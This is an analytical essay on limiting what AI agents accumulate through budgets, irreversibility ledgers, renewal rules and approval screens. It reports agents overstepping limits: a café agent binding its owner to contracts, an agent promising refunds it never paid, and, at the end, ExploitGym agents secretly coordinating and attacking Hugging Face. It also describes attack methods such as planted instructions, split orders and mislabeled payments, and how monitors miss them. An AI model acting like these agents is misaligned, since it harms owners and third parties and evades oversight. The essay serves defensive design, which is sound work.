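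An attacker can also drain the budget to stop the agent from working. After the simulated attack, the budget takes two hours to refill from zero to 600. Helper agents share the budget, so they have to wait too. Parkinson and colleagues regard this as a loss of service, not a safety failure, and note that an unexpectedly empty budget is a sign to the owner that something is wrong. However, the issuer withdraws every leased permission at once, which could leave a legitimate task half finished.

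An agent with too small a budget is useless, while a very large budget barely restrains it. If a request exceeds the agent's remaining budget, the issuer asks the owner instead of refusing, which avoids some of the lost work that Salim and colleagues feared. But this brings back the approval prompts that prices were supposed to reduce, and owners may approve them without much thought. Combining 22 requests into one question should help, but whether people then decide more carefully is untested. A misled agent can also learn from visible prices which resources are sensitive, much as a curious employee could learn which patient is famous, though broad price bands would reveal less.

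The ceiling can block legitimate work however large the budget is. Suppose a company decides to release some of its private code. An agent that has read comments from outsiders and then opens the private code can't write to the public repository, so it can't publish the release. Starting a new session doesn't help if that session needs the same three properties. The owner can approve a one-time exception, or a trusted program can check and clean the code before passing it to a separate session that never had access to the private repository. In either case, someone has to decide what is safe to publish or write the program that decides.

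## Commitments and actions that cannot be undone

Charging for access by the minute would not have stopped the warehouse pipeline from signing the rental contract in month 3. Signing took a moment and the first payment was $4,000, but the contract bound the company to pay $144,000. The owner can refuse a commitment like this only before the agent makes it, so the ledger has to charge the full amount at that point, even if the payments are due much later.

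The $90,000 lifetime cap counts only payments, so it would have taken effect too late. In month 12 the company still owed the landlord $108,000, so it would have had to breach the contract or raise the cap.

The right charge is the contract's residual loss, which depends on how the company could exit the contract. If the company cannot leave early or sublet, the residual loss at signing is the full $144,000. If a break clause lets it leave at any time for six months' rent, the residual loss is $24,000. The table adds the residual loss to what the pipeline has already spent.

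| End of month | Spent so far | Exposure without a break clause | Exposure with a break clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $24,000 | $164,000 | $48,000 |
| 6 | $48,000 | $176,000 | $72,000 |
| 12 | $96,000 | $200,000 | $120,000 |

The $150,000 cap on spending plus obligations blocks the contract without the clause but would have allowed it with the clause. Without the clause, the company takes on the whole obligation at signing, and each payment only moves $4,000 from obligations to spending. With the clause, each payment adds $4,000 to what the company can't get back, until the last six months, when staying in the contract costs no more than leaving it.

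The lower charge is correct only if someone would use the break clause. Many break clauses apply on fixed dates and require written notice, and a company that misses the date is again committed to the remaining rent. The ledger therefore has to raise the charge when such a deadline passes.

### Obligations in public law

The US government has faced the same problem. A department incurs an obligation when it signs a contract, but may not pay until years later. In the nineteenth century, some departments signed contracts for more money than they had, and Congress felt bound to pay. The Antideficiency Act now forbids federal officials to spend or take on obligations beyond the amount Congress has made available. It also generally forbids them to sign contracts before Congress has provided the money.

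Federal budget rules account for break clauses in much the same way as the table. For most ordinary leases that the government can cancel, an agency must have funds for the first year's rent plus the cost of cancelling. For the warehouse, that would be $72,000 ($48,000 + $24,000), compared with $144,000 if the agency could not cancel the lease.

The Act relies partly on penalties for officials who break it. An AI agent has no career or liberty to lose, so an owner who applies the same rule to an agent needs software that blocks prohibited commitments before the agent makes them.

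### A café's electricity contract

AI agents already sign contracts that last as long as the warehouse lease. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that gives agents real businesses to run, put an agent called Mona in charge of a Stockholm café that opened in April 2026. According to AP's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (2026), the company told Mona to run the café profitably and work out the details itself. Mona then arranged contracts for electricity and internet.

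The length of the electricity contract comes from a second-hand account, tportal's Croatian news report *Kafićem u Stockholmu upravlja AI*. According to the report, Mona signed for three years with the utility Vattenfall without comparing prices. It chose Vattenfall because the company didn't ask for BankID, the digital identity that most Swedish business requires and that Mona couldn't use. The missing credential therefore affected which supplier the agent chose but didn't prevent it from binding its owner to a contract.

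Mona's money shrank much faster than its obligations. It started with 300,000 kronor, about $28,000, and less than three months later it had 18,486 kronor left, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). AP attributes much of the spending to one-time setup costs. In November the café still had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many days running the model cost as much as the café took in or more, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*. tportal gives neither the price of the electricity nor the cost of ending the contract early, so the residual loss on the contract is unknown. It may be small, since a closed café uses little power, but the bank balance would not have shown it.

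### Four classes of action

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions by how far anyone can undo them:

- no effect, such as reading a file or querying a database;
- reversible, where an exact opposite exists, such as creating a file that the agent can delete;
- compensable, where no exact opposite exists but a further step makes the result acceptable, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee or sending a correction to an email;
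- irreversible, where nothing repairs the result at a reasonable price, such as a settled payment or the deletion of the only copy of some data.

The classes come from database research. In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed splitting a long transaction into steps, each with its own compensating step, and called the result a saga.

Zhai and colleagues study a user who changes the instructions while an agent is working. If an earlier action conflicts with the new instructions, undoing it costs nothing if it belongs to the first class, usually little if it belongs to the second, and always something if it belongs to the third. If it belongs to the fourth, the agent can't fully satisfy the new instructions. This result follows directly from the definitions of the classes, so it isn't a discovery about agents. But it shows that a better model can't reduce these costs after the action. An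 owner can reduce them beforehand, for example by choosing suppliers that accept cancellations or by moving irreversible steps to the end of a plan. The warehouse company that abandons its project in month 10 is in the same position as the user who changes the instructions.

They also define a reversibility ratio, the share of an agent's tools that fall in the first two classes, which an owner can calculate before work starts. However, the ratio does not account for how much each tool can commit. A pipeline with nine read-only tools and one that signs contracts scores 0.9, but a single use of the contract-signing tool can create a $144,000 obligation.

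An action can also become irreversible over time. A purchase may be refundable for 14 days and final afterwards, and a deleted file is recoverable until the last backup expires. A ledger that records reversibility only once, when the action happens, will later be wrong.

### Testing the classes on five commitments

The table applies the classes to five things an agent might do in an ordinary month. The figures are illustrative.

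| Action | Class | Paid on the first day | Cost to end it at once | Cost if it runs for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire at $3,000 a month, one month's notice | Compensable | $0 | $3,000 | $36,000 |
| Email promising a customer a $500 refund | Compensable | $0 | Up to $500 | $500 |
| Subscription at $100 a month | Compensable | $100 | $100 | $1,200 |
| $50,000 loan, $1,000 fee, 8% interest | Compensable | $1,000 | $1,000 | $5,000, plus any principal the agent has spent |
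| Rented server at $2 an hour, billed monthly | Reversible | $0 | $2 | $17,520 |

The hire fits its class fairly well. Fortune (2026) reported that the lead agent at the Stockholm café advertised the job, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made the offers. In Andon Labs' San Francisco shop, another agent hired two full-time workers, but the company is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. The agent's choice therefore binds its owner from the day of the offer, before any wages are due. A month's pay settles a mistaken hire for the owner, but the worker may have left another job to take this one.

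The email is harder to classify. AP reported that in an earlier Andon Labs trial, an agent running a vending machine business promised customers refunds and never paid them. A ledger of payments would miss these promises because no money moved. Classifying tools doesn't help either, because the same tool can send a greeting or bind the company. Mona, for example, arranged the café's internet contract by email. An owner can require the agent to make all promises through a separate tool that records them, but a customer may still rely on an ordinary message that sounds like a promise. Software that uses a model to read outgoing messages could catch some of these, but the model would sometimes misread them.

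Residual loss is a poor guide for the subscription and the server. It is small because both are cheap to end, but this holds only if the owner ends them, and a forgotten server costs $17,520 a year. For anything that runs until someone stops it, the ledger can instead charge the cost up to the date the permission next expires. On a seven-day lease, the server's charge would be 168 hours × $2 per hour = $336, and each renewal would add another $336.

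A loan brings money in, so a cap on net spending would count it as extra budget. An agent with $10,000 left could borrow $50,000, pay a $1,000 fee, and spend the remaining $59,000. The ledger should charge the fee and interest when the agent signs, and it should not add the $50,000 to the budget. Every dollar the agent then spends, including borrowed money, counts against the original cap.

Advance sales work like loans. tportal reported that Mona sold one customer 300 prepaid coffees for 9,000 kronor. The sale raised the café's balance and left it owing 300 coffees.

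Undoing an agent's action can also create work for people other than its owner. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of emails headed "EMERGENCY" that Mona sent to suppliers to cancel or change its orders. The suppliers' staff did that work, and a cap on the owner's spending would not have counted it.

### The irreversibility budget

An owner with many agents needs to add up residual losses across all of them. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) propose adding the residual loss from every outside effect to a running total. An earlier governance proposal for military AI agents used the same name for an additive cap that a person could reauthorise. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler consider simple addition adequate for occasional, supervised actions but not for large groups of agents that react to the same events.

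Nobody knows in advance exactly how much an owner will recover from an action that goes wrong, so the charge is a high quantile of the possible losses. If the charge is set at the 95th percentile, the loss exceeds it in one case out of twenty. In Mohammadi's simulation, the company recovers 75% of a purchase's value on average, but the 95th-percentile loss is 52% of the value. A $15,000 purchase therefore has an expected loss of $3,750 and a charge of $7,800.

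The charge to an agent's budget depends on the type of action as well as its size. A cancelled draft order, a completed order and a signed long-term contract for the same sum leave very different unrecoverable losses. Counting each as one unit would charge too little for the contract, and treating each as a total loss would block harmless drafts. When losses can't be measured in the same unit, as with money, leaked data and legal exposure, the charge can be a list of separate amounts.

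Each charge goes to three ledgers, for the agent, the workflow it belongs to, and the organisation that owns them. Approval works as follows:

1. A trusted pricing service looks up the charge from the tool's specification. The agent can't set or alter it.
2. In one indivisible step, the software reserves the charge in all three ledgers. If any of them would then exceed its budget, it refuses the action instead.
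3. It later confirms or cancels the reservation, as with spending caps, and a successful compensation also brings a refund.

Suppose an agent has $20,000 left in its budget, its workflow has $12,000 and the organisation has $6,000. The software refuses a $7,800 purchase because it exceeds the organisation's remaining budget, although the agent's own budget would cover it.

An agent controlled by an attacker might describe a final payment as refundable to get a lower charge. To prevent this, the software works out the type of action from evidence outside the agent, such as the tool's identity, its signed specification and the address that receives the request. It later compares the charge with the receipt. If it can't identify an action, it applies the highest charge of any type that could match.

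*Insuring Every Action* (2026) describes a similar gate that reserves a cautious charge before each action. If the actual loss is lower, the gate doesn't return the difference but keeps it as data for future pricing. An agent's authority can therefore run out sooner than its actual losses would justify.

### Fifty purchasing agents

Mohammadi tested the budget in a simulation of a company with 50 purchasing agents, each responsible for one product line. An agent may place orders of up to $50,000, with a limit on how often it can order. The median order is about $15,000. The company tolerates $250,000 of exposure over a trading day, which the simulation divides into 1,000 steps. On a calm day, each agent has a 0.0005 probability of proposing a purchase at each step, so the 50 agents propose about 25 purchases. Then a supplier's price alert raises the probability to 0.05 for 50 steps. Before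 any limits apply, this produces about 125 proposals in a twentieth of the day.

One version of the company had only the limits on each agent, and the other also had the shared budget, set equal to the tolerance. Each version ran 300 times. With only the limits on each agent, every purchase was within those limits, but the company exceeded its tolerance in every run. Its exposure averaged $600,000, or 2.4 times the tolerance. With the shared budget, the company never exceeded its tolerance, and its exposure averaged $120,000, or 0.48 times the tolerance.

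About half the budget goes unused because the charges are cautious. The ledger charges 52% of each purchase's value, but the average loss is 25%, so losses average only 48% of the amount charged (0.25/0.52). An owner who wants protection against unlucky recoveries gives up purchases that would usually have been safe.

The overshoot grew with the number of agents.

| Agents | Exposure with limits on each agent only, as a multiple of the tolerance |
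|---|---|
| 10 | Within tolerance |
| 50 | 2.4 |
| 200 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 48 |

With the shared budget, exposure stayed near 0.48 regardless of the number of agents. Mohammadi kept the tolerance fixed at $250,000, and 20 times as many agents produced 20 times the overshoot, so the figure of 48 is roughly what multiplication would give. A company with a thousand purchasing agents might accept a larger tolerance. But with per-agent limits, the total allowed grows with every agent the company adds, and nobody has to approve the increase.

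Dividing the tolerance equally among the 50 agents would also cap the total, but each would get $5,000, less than the $7,800 charge for a median order.

Mohammadi also simulated an attacker who tried to move $1.5 million by splitting it into orders below the limit. Per-agent limits allowed the full amount, and exposure reached 3.9 times the tolerance. The shared budget allowed $459,000, however small the orders, because it tracks their total value, not their number. Capping each agent at 5% of the budget lowered this to $200,000, even with 40 agents working together.

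A circuit breaker, which stops all agents once observed losses reach the tolerance, worked well only when losses were visible immediately. In that case, exposure ended at 1.03 times the tolerance. When losses took 50 steps to become visible, exposure reached 2.2 times the tolerance because the agents kept buying in the meantime.

### What the budget blocked

Setting the budget equal to the tolerance allowed all ordinary purchases before the price alert, but only 14% of those during it. Most of the refused purchases may have made sense individually, since prices were rising. The agents had used up the budget, so the company also had to refuse ordinary purchases until the budget refilled.

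A smaller budget did little harm to ordinary work before the alert. With a budget of half the tolerance, the company still completed 93% of its routine purchases. A larger budget allowed more of the rush but weakened the protection. With a budget of twice the tolerance, the company exceeded that tolerance in 33% of runs.

Two changes recovered much of the lost work. With one shared ledger, a misbehaving workflow used so much of the budget that another workflow, which was working correctly, completed only 48% of its purchases. Limiting each workflow to 60% of the budget raised that figure to 89%. For work after the rush, Mohammadi added an authority that could approve up to 50 extra actions per window. This raised the share of later purchases that went ahead to 93% and added $75,000 of exposure.

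The extra approvals draw on a separate allocation instead of refilling the ordinary budget, so the owner can see how much exposure came from exceptions. Mohammadi limits their number because unlimited overrides would let people keep approving actions beyond the budget.

Reserving and confirming a charge in all three ledgers took only 2.6 microseconds on one machine that kept everything in memory. A real system would take longer because it would also have to write each charge to permanent storage and coordinate between machines.

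### Wrong prices and shared causes

As with the tokens for secret documents, the budget limits only the sum of the charges, so losses can exceed the tolerance if the charges are too low. When Mohammadi halved the charges, the company exceeded its tolerance in 32% of runs. When they were multiplied by four, the company carried out only 5%, by value, of the purchases it wanted. It's safer to set the charges too high than too low, because an owner notices blocked purchases quickly but may not notice low charges until the losses occur.

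When the charges were right, a ledger with separate charges for refundable and final payments allowed 1.8 times as much spending on a mixture of the two as a cap on face value did. The advantage fell to 1.2 times as the two types became more alike. But attacking agents could exploit the distinction by labeling final transfers as refundable. When they succeeded, they moved $1.0 million, and the company exceeded its tolerance in 77% of runs.

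The charges also fail when losses share a cause. In one test, the event that triggered the rush also cut average recovery from 75% to 25%, as might happen if every buyer tried to cancel at once. Purchases then lost an average of 75% of their value, but the charge was only 52%, and the company exceeded its tolerance in 59% of runs. Raising the charges during the rush helped only if the software detected the change almost at once. With a delay of five steps in a 50-step rush, 39% of runs still exceeded the tolerance, and with a delay of ten steps the detector made no improvement.

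Mohammadi examined 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks to find out whether agents act together. In one benchmark, the same planted instruction caused the same outside effect in 84% of the agents that encountered it, on average, even though they were working on different tasks. This is good evidence that one attack can affect many agents at once. In the other, agents given the same task tended to take the same actions, which is less surprising. Neither benchmark records a company's agents responding to a real market event.

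A quantile also leaves out rare disasters. Suppose an action has a 4% chance of losing $1 million and otherwise loses nothing. Its 95th-percentile loss is zero, so an agent could take it any number of times under the ledger. After 20 independent actions of this kind, the chance of at least one $1 million loss is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56%.

Mohammadi acknowledges that this measure, known in finance as value at risk, doesn't add up properly across actions, and names expected shortfall as an alternative. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, which here is $800,000. It seems the better choice for actions that nobody can undo, but it requires an estimate of how bad the worst cases are, and owners will rarely have the data to make one.

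The simulation tests the accounting but not whether the charges are accurate. Mohammadi built the losses and the charges from the same assumptions, so the successful runs show only that the ledger adds correctly and refuses actions in time. A company would have to estimate its charges from its own records, and it may have no records for a new kind of contract.

### Commitments that outlast the window

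Each irreversibility budget refills after a set time window, so an attacker can spread a campaign over several windows. In Mohammadi's test, a campaign spread over three windows got 72% of its value through. Replacing the resets with one ledger for the whole period, set at 1.5 times the tolerance, either shut down ordinary work or restrained nothing, depending on the circumstances.

This problem can arise without an attacker. With a monthly window, the three-year warehouse contract would count against the budget in month 3 but not in month 4, with 35 payments left. A trading desk can reasonably reset its limit each day if it closes its positions each day, but the contract would stay open after the reset.

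An owner can keep the charge in the ledger until the obligation ends, whatever happens to the rest of the budget. With a $150,000 limit on outstanding commitments, the rental contract without a break clause would leave the pipeline $6,000 for all its other commitments in month 3. Each monthly rent payment would then free another $4,000.

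## Renewal: what a fresh approval resets

A renewal is a fresh approval that extends a lease or refills a budget. A limit that always gets renewed limits nothing over time. The script that renewed an agent's lease every night had this effect, as did the resetting windows that let simulated attackers get 72% of a campaign's value past Mohammadi's irreversibility budget. An owner can choose among three rules:

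- automatic renewal, in which the limit refills at a set time without anyone deciding;
- renewal on request, in which the agent asks for more and an approver judges that request;
- renewal on review, in which the approver sees the whole ledger since the start before deciding.

The owner also has to decide what an approval does to the count. By the end of month 11, the warehouse pipeline has spent $88,000 of its $90,000 lifetime cap. If an approval resets the count to zero, the pipeline can spend another $90,000, for a total of $178,000. If the approval raises the cap by $6,000 without changing the count, the pipeline can spend the $8,000 planned for month 12 and then needs another approval.

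### Counters that a PIN resets

Payment law has used resetting counters for years. EU rules require strong customer authentication for most electronic payments, meaning at least two independent proofs of identity, such as a card and a PIN. The technical standards in Delegated Regulation 2018/389 exempt small payments until a counter reaches its limit.

| Payment | Limit per payment | Total since the last strong check | Number since the last strong check |
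|---|---|---|---|
| Contactless, in a shop | €50 | €150 | 5 |
| Online | €30 | €100 | 5 |

The payment provider limits either the total amount or the number of payments made without a strong check. A provider that counts online payments can allow five of €30, or €150, before requiring a check, while one that adds up the amounts has to require it sooner. Either way, a strong check resets the counter to zero. A customer who enters a PIN once a week could make about €150 of unchecked contactless payments each week, or about €7,800 a year.

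Resetting the counter after a correct PIN makes sense for card theft. A thief usually doesn't know the PIN, so the counter limits the loss, and a correct PIN is good evidence that the customer is present. With an agent, the concern is whether anyone wants the total it has accumulated. A PIN doesn't show that, because the rightful owner can enter one every month without ever looking at the sum.

A 2022 amendment left these amounts unchanged but extended a related time limit. In July 2023, the period for which an app can read a customer's account data between strong checks rose from 90 days to 180. The European Commission made the change because, it said, frequent checks disrupted these services. Each renewal takes the customer some effort, and a regulator may respond by requiring fewer of them.

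### Consents with totals and end dates

In the UK, a customer can let a firm take variable recurring payments from a bank account, which are repeated payments of differing amounts. Under the open banking standard, the consent sets a maximum for each payment and a maximum total for each period, such as a week or a month. It can also have an end date. The period limit resets automatically, so a consent for £500 a month with no end date permits £6,000 a year until the customer cancels it.

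AP2, a protocol for payments by AI agents that Google launched in 2025, can also express a total that doesn't refill. The user signs a mandate, and the agent can then pay within its constraints while the user is away. AP2's *Payment Mandate* includes these fields, shown with the examples from the specification:

| Field | What it limits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| payment.amount_range | Each payment | $10.00 to $100.50 |
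| payment.agent_recurrence | How often the agent may pay and, optionally, how many times | Monthly, at most 12 times |
| payment.budget | The sum of all payments under the mandate | $1,000 |
| payment.execution_date | The dates between which a payment may take place | 31 March to 30 April 2026 |
| exp | The life of the mandate itself | One hour from signing |

Twelve payments of $100.50 would total $1,206, but the budget allows a payment only if its amount plus all earlier payments under the mandate is at most $1,000. Whoever checks the mandate therefore has to keep a running total. The specification defines the maximum in an amount range as a whole number of cents but gives 100.50 as an example, and it states no unit for the budget's maximum. Software that interprets 1,000 as dollars when the user meant cents would allow 100 times the intended total.

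AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends that a mandate for an absent user expire as soon as the task allows. To prevent one authorisation from covering several purchases, it also forbids the agent to present another such mandate until it has received a rejection receipt for the last one. But the running total covers only one mandate. A user who signs a new $1,000 mandate every month authorises $12,000 a year, and none of these fields tracks the total across mandates.

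In Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), a draft specification, the user signs constraints such as an amount range and a list of approved merchants. An outside draft submitted to the IETF, an internet standards body, also lists budgets and recurrence among these constraints. When the agent buys on its own, the user's delegation lasts between 24 hours and 30 days, and the agent's final authorisation for a payment lasts about five minutes. The user must therefore sign again at least every 30 days for the agent to keep buying, but can do so without reviewing past purchases.

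AP2's budget counts payments, so it would record the warehouse pipeline's 36-month rental contract as $4,000 on the day of signing.

### Raising a limit without refilling it

Dakota, a payment software company, had the reset problem in its own product. Its customers sign mandates that limit what an agent may spend. Nobody can edit a signed mandate, so a customer who wanted a higher limit had to cancel the old one and create another. The software counted spending per mandate, so the replacement started from zero, which "silently gave the agent a fresh budget", according to Dakota's *Amend a mandate*.

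Customers can now add a new version to an existing mandate, and past spending carries over. If an agent has spent $9,000 of a $10,000 monthly limit and the customer raises the limit to $20,000, the agent has $11,000 left. Under the old method, it would have had $20,000 left and could have spent up to $29,000 that month.

Dakota also closed some less obvious ways to refill a budget. Each payee can have its own limit, so adding a payee could let the agent spend more without anyone changing an amount. A customer who adds a payee must therefore have an overall ceiling in place. The signer whom a mandate governs can't sign amendments to it, and each signature is valid for only one version. Lowering the limit below what the agent has already spent stops all payments until the window ends.

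These rules keep the count only within the current window, so a monthly limit still starts from zero the next month. The feature is new and in beta testing, and the documentation describes its design but not how customers use it.

### What a 93% approval rate shows

Renewal on request works only if approvers sometimes refuse. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* mentions that users accept 93% of permission prompts, a figure that Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite. Anthropic doesn't give the sample, the period or a breakdown by task. The figure shows that prompts rarely stop an action, but not that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 93% of requests if 93% of them were safe.

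Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) has better evidence. It reports a 97% approval rate and an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

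Fatigue or habit is a more likely cause of the decline during a session than the testers' lack of personal stake. They weren't working on their own code, so they may have cared less than real users, but that would affect early prompts as well as late ones. Anthropic also published the results to support its product, an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands.

Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual prompts. Part of this gap may come from people wanting the work done differently rather than being more vigilant. Still, it suggests that people think more carefully when asked about a whole piece of work than about one command, which favours tying renewal to a review.

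Many users replace renewal on request with automatic renewal by writing rules that let an agent run commands without asking. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had such a rule for at least some shell commands. About 5% of users allowed any command, and another 43% had rules that Anthropic considers nearly equivalent.

A model could judge the requests instead, but it can also mistake an old approval for a new one. In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic ran its automated check on 52 real actions where the agent had overstepped, and the check missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that its staff examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented, for example because the user had approved a similar action before. Anthropic advises against using the check in place of careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

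### What a renewal request should show

A request for "$8,000 for month 12 of the warehouse project" is accurate but gives the approver almost no information about cumulative resource use. The table shows four additions that would help, filled in for the warehouse pipeline at the start of month 12.

| Item | What the request would show |
|---|---|
| Total so far | $88,000 paid out of a $90,000 cap; this request brings it to $96,000 |
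| Commitments still open | 27 rent payments, or $108,000, with no way to leave early |
| Unused access | Nine of the eleven credentials now held, which this month's plan doesn't need |
| What the approval completes | A pipeline with premises, a freight account and write access to the inventory, able to store and ship goods |

The ledger can supply the figures. Dakota already shows how much an agent has spent under a limit, how much scheduled payments will take and how much remains. Stating what an approval completes is harder because it means connecting the request to earlier steps.

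*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether making that connection helps. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool and recipient are both permitted, and only the history shows that the request breaks the user's instruction.

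The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the approval screen. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The exact action, the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
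| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts, first the exact action and then the user's instruction and the log. Stating the combined effect as well reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this benefit is uncertain because the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests both with and without that statement. Accumulation over a year involves longer chains, so a single sentence stating the combined effect may not be enough. Real approvers would also see a far smaller share of unsafe requests than the one in two in the study, which makes habitual approval more likely.

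A software monitor also did better with the history. Hossain and colleagues built one that records what the agent does and traces where each file came from. It caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, compared with 16 when it ran without its cumulative record.

Hossain and colleagues' screen quotes the user's original instruction word for word, takes the action's details from the monitor instead of the agent's description, and links each statement to the events behind it. It also shows when evidence is missing. A renewal request could follow the same design. Otherwise an approver might trust a confident summary that is wrong, a risk that Hossain and colleagues acknowledge but did not test.

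Approvals also need protection, because an agent that can approve its own requests can renew its own limits. In a Biometric Update opinion piece, *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, product manager Vivek Vuppala argues that a confirmation should cover one request, expire if unused and record what the person saw. For riskier requests, the person should supply something the agent can't produce, such as a fingerprint.

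### Whether people can keep reviewing

In Hossain and colleagues' study, the screens that reduced unsafe approvals most also took about twice as long to read as the plain prompt. Anthropic estimates that developers get prompts for dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. At 33 seconds each, 100 decisions would take 55 minutes.

American officials disagreed at a conference in October about how much human oversight AI agents need, according to MeriTalk (2026). Ajay Phogat, who advises the chief information officer of Customs and Border Protection, said that a human must always be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He preferred to let the tools work and report back, with restricted privileges and continuous monitoring. *Beyond Code Generation*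 (Bhati, 2026), a review of research on coding agents, comes closer to Rojas's position. It argues that if a person has to read every line, agents can produce no more than people can review, and it recommends matching review to the risk.

A person can be in the loop without approving every step, so Phogat and Rojas may disagree less than it seems. The work of renewal depends on the number of renewals, not the number of actions. If a full monthly review of the warehouse ledger took an hour, the company would spend 12 hours a year on it. A company with 50 such pipelines would spend 600 hours, or about a third of one person's working year. That seems practical for pipelines that sign contracts, but probably not for every small agent in a company.

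### The three rules in month 12

The warehouse pipeline needs a renewal in month 12, because another $8,000 would take it past its $90,000 cap.

Automatic renewal replenishes the budget without anyone reviewing the project. The pipeline gets another $90,000, enough to continue through month 22, and all eleven of its credentials stay active.

With renewal on request, the approver sees a plan for $8,000 that resembles the eleven before it and has little reason to refuse. If approval resets the count, the result is the same as with automatic renewal, except that someone has to approve it. If approval only raises the cap by $6,000, the pipeline has to ask again in month 13 and every month after. The total then grows only with approval, but the approver sees the same small request each month, so approving becomes a habit. Credentials can lapse under this rule if the pipeline doesn't ask to keep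 them, but it may ask to keep them all.

When renewal requires a review, the approver sees the $88,000 already spent, the $108,000 still owed and the nine idle credentials. The approver can remove the credentials and ask whether the company still wants a second warehouse. If the answer is unclear, the company can raise the cap by $2,000 to cover December's rent and hold back the other $4,000 of planned spending. Exposure stays at $196,000 instead of rising to $200,000.

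Even this review comes too late to prevent most of the exposure, because the pipeline has already signed the rental contract. The same review just before the signing in month 3 would have shown that exposure was about to rise from $16,000 to $164,000. A yearly review, or one that starts only when the money runs out, would not have happened in time. The owner can instead require a full review whenever a request would bind the company beyond the next renewal date. If the rental contract was the pipeline's only long commitment, this rule would have added one review that year.

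## Whether limits prevent accumulation: the argument and its premises

The main argument for limits is that they bound an agent whatever it intends, because a cap requires only a sum. The argument has five premises:

1. The harm the owner fears takes more than the cap allows.
2. Everything the agent gains passes through the ledger.
3. The price the ledger records matches what the agent gains.
4. Copies, sub-agents and successors share one account.
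5. Renewals don't hand back what the cap withheld.

If all five premises are true, the conclusion follows by arithmetic. The software refuses any action that would take the recorded total past the cap. The recorded total equals the real total, because the ledger records everything, every price is right and there is only one account. The cap stays where the owner set it, which is too low to allow the harm. This reasoning does not depend on the agent's purpose, so the conclusion holds even if a thief controls the agent.

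When some premises fail, a rough bound shows how much each failure matters:

total gain ≤ k × m × (1 + n) × cap + U

Here k is the real value the agent gets for each dollar in the ledger, m is the number of separate accounts it can draw on, n is the number of renewals that reset the count, and U is everything the ledger misses. With a perfect ledger, k and m are 1, n and U are 0, and the bound is the cap itself. If the warehouse pipeline has a $90,000 lifetime cap, recorded prices at half their correct level, three accounts and one renewal that resets the count, the bound becomes 2 × 3 × 2 × $90,000 = $1,080,000. An owner can offset errors in k, m and n by lowering the cap, but not U, which doesn't depend on the cap.

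### Harms that cost less than the cap

Many harms require few resources. Deleting the only copy of a database costs a fraction of a cent, and an agent with the wrong two permissions can leak a customer list in seconds. A resource cap low enough to prevent such harms would also stop the agent from working.

A defender of caps can reply that other limits cover single harmful actions. The owner can withhold a permission, forbid a combination of permissions or require approval for each use. Caps are for harms that an agent can cause only by gathering a lot first, through steps that each look harmless. This reply is sound, but the owner then has to check for each harm whether the agent must accumulate resources to cause it, by working out the way that takes the fewest. The agent can't store another firm's goods in the second warehouse without renting it, so the $150,000 cap on spending plus obligations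 prevents this by blocking the rental contract. Stealing the customer list takes one query and one message, so no useful cap prevents it.

The minimum cost of causing a harm can also fall. If the price of computing halves every year, $10,000 buys four times as much computing after two years, so an owner who sets a cap in dollars and never revises it allows the agent more computing each year.

### Gains that no ledger records

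A ledger of payments records what the agent paid, which may have little to do with what it got. Some gains leave a small entry or none:

- knowledge, such as which landlords accept late payment or what kind of plan the evaluator always passes;
- goodwill, such as a carrier's willingness to ship now and bill later;
- working code, such as a script that does an hour of daily work;
- accounts at outside services, which are often free to open.

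If the pipeline uses $40 worth of tokens to write a script that saves $300 a month, the ledger shows $40.

The best reply is that the ledger can count these gains when the agent uses them. Knowing a landlord's terms has no effect until the pipeline signs a contract, and the cap applies to the contract. This works as long as the agent can act only through the software that keeps the ledger. Knowledge and code still let it do more with each dollar the ledger allows, which raises k. Outside accounts are a bigger problem because they can give the agent ways to act outside that software.

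### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

An incident in July 2026 shows how much agents can gather in this way. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must use a given flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that its models compromised parts of both companies' systems.

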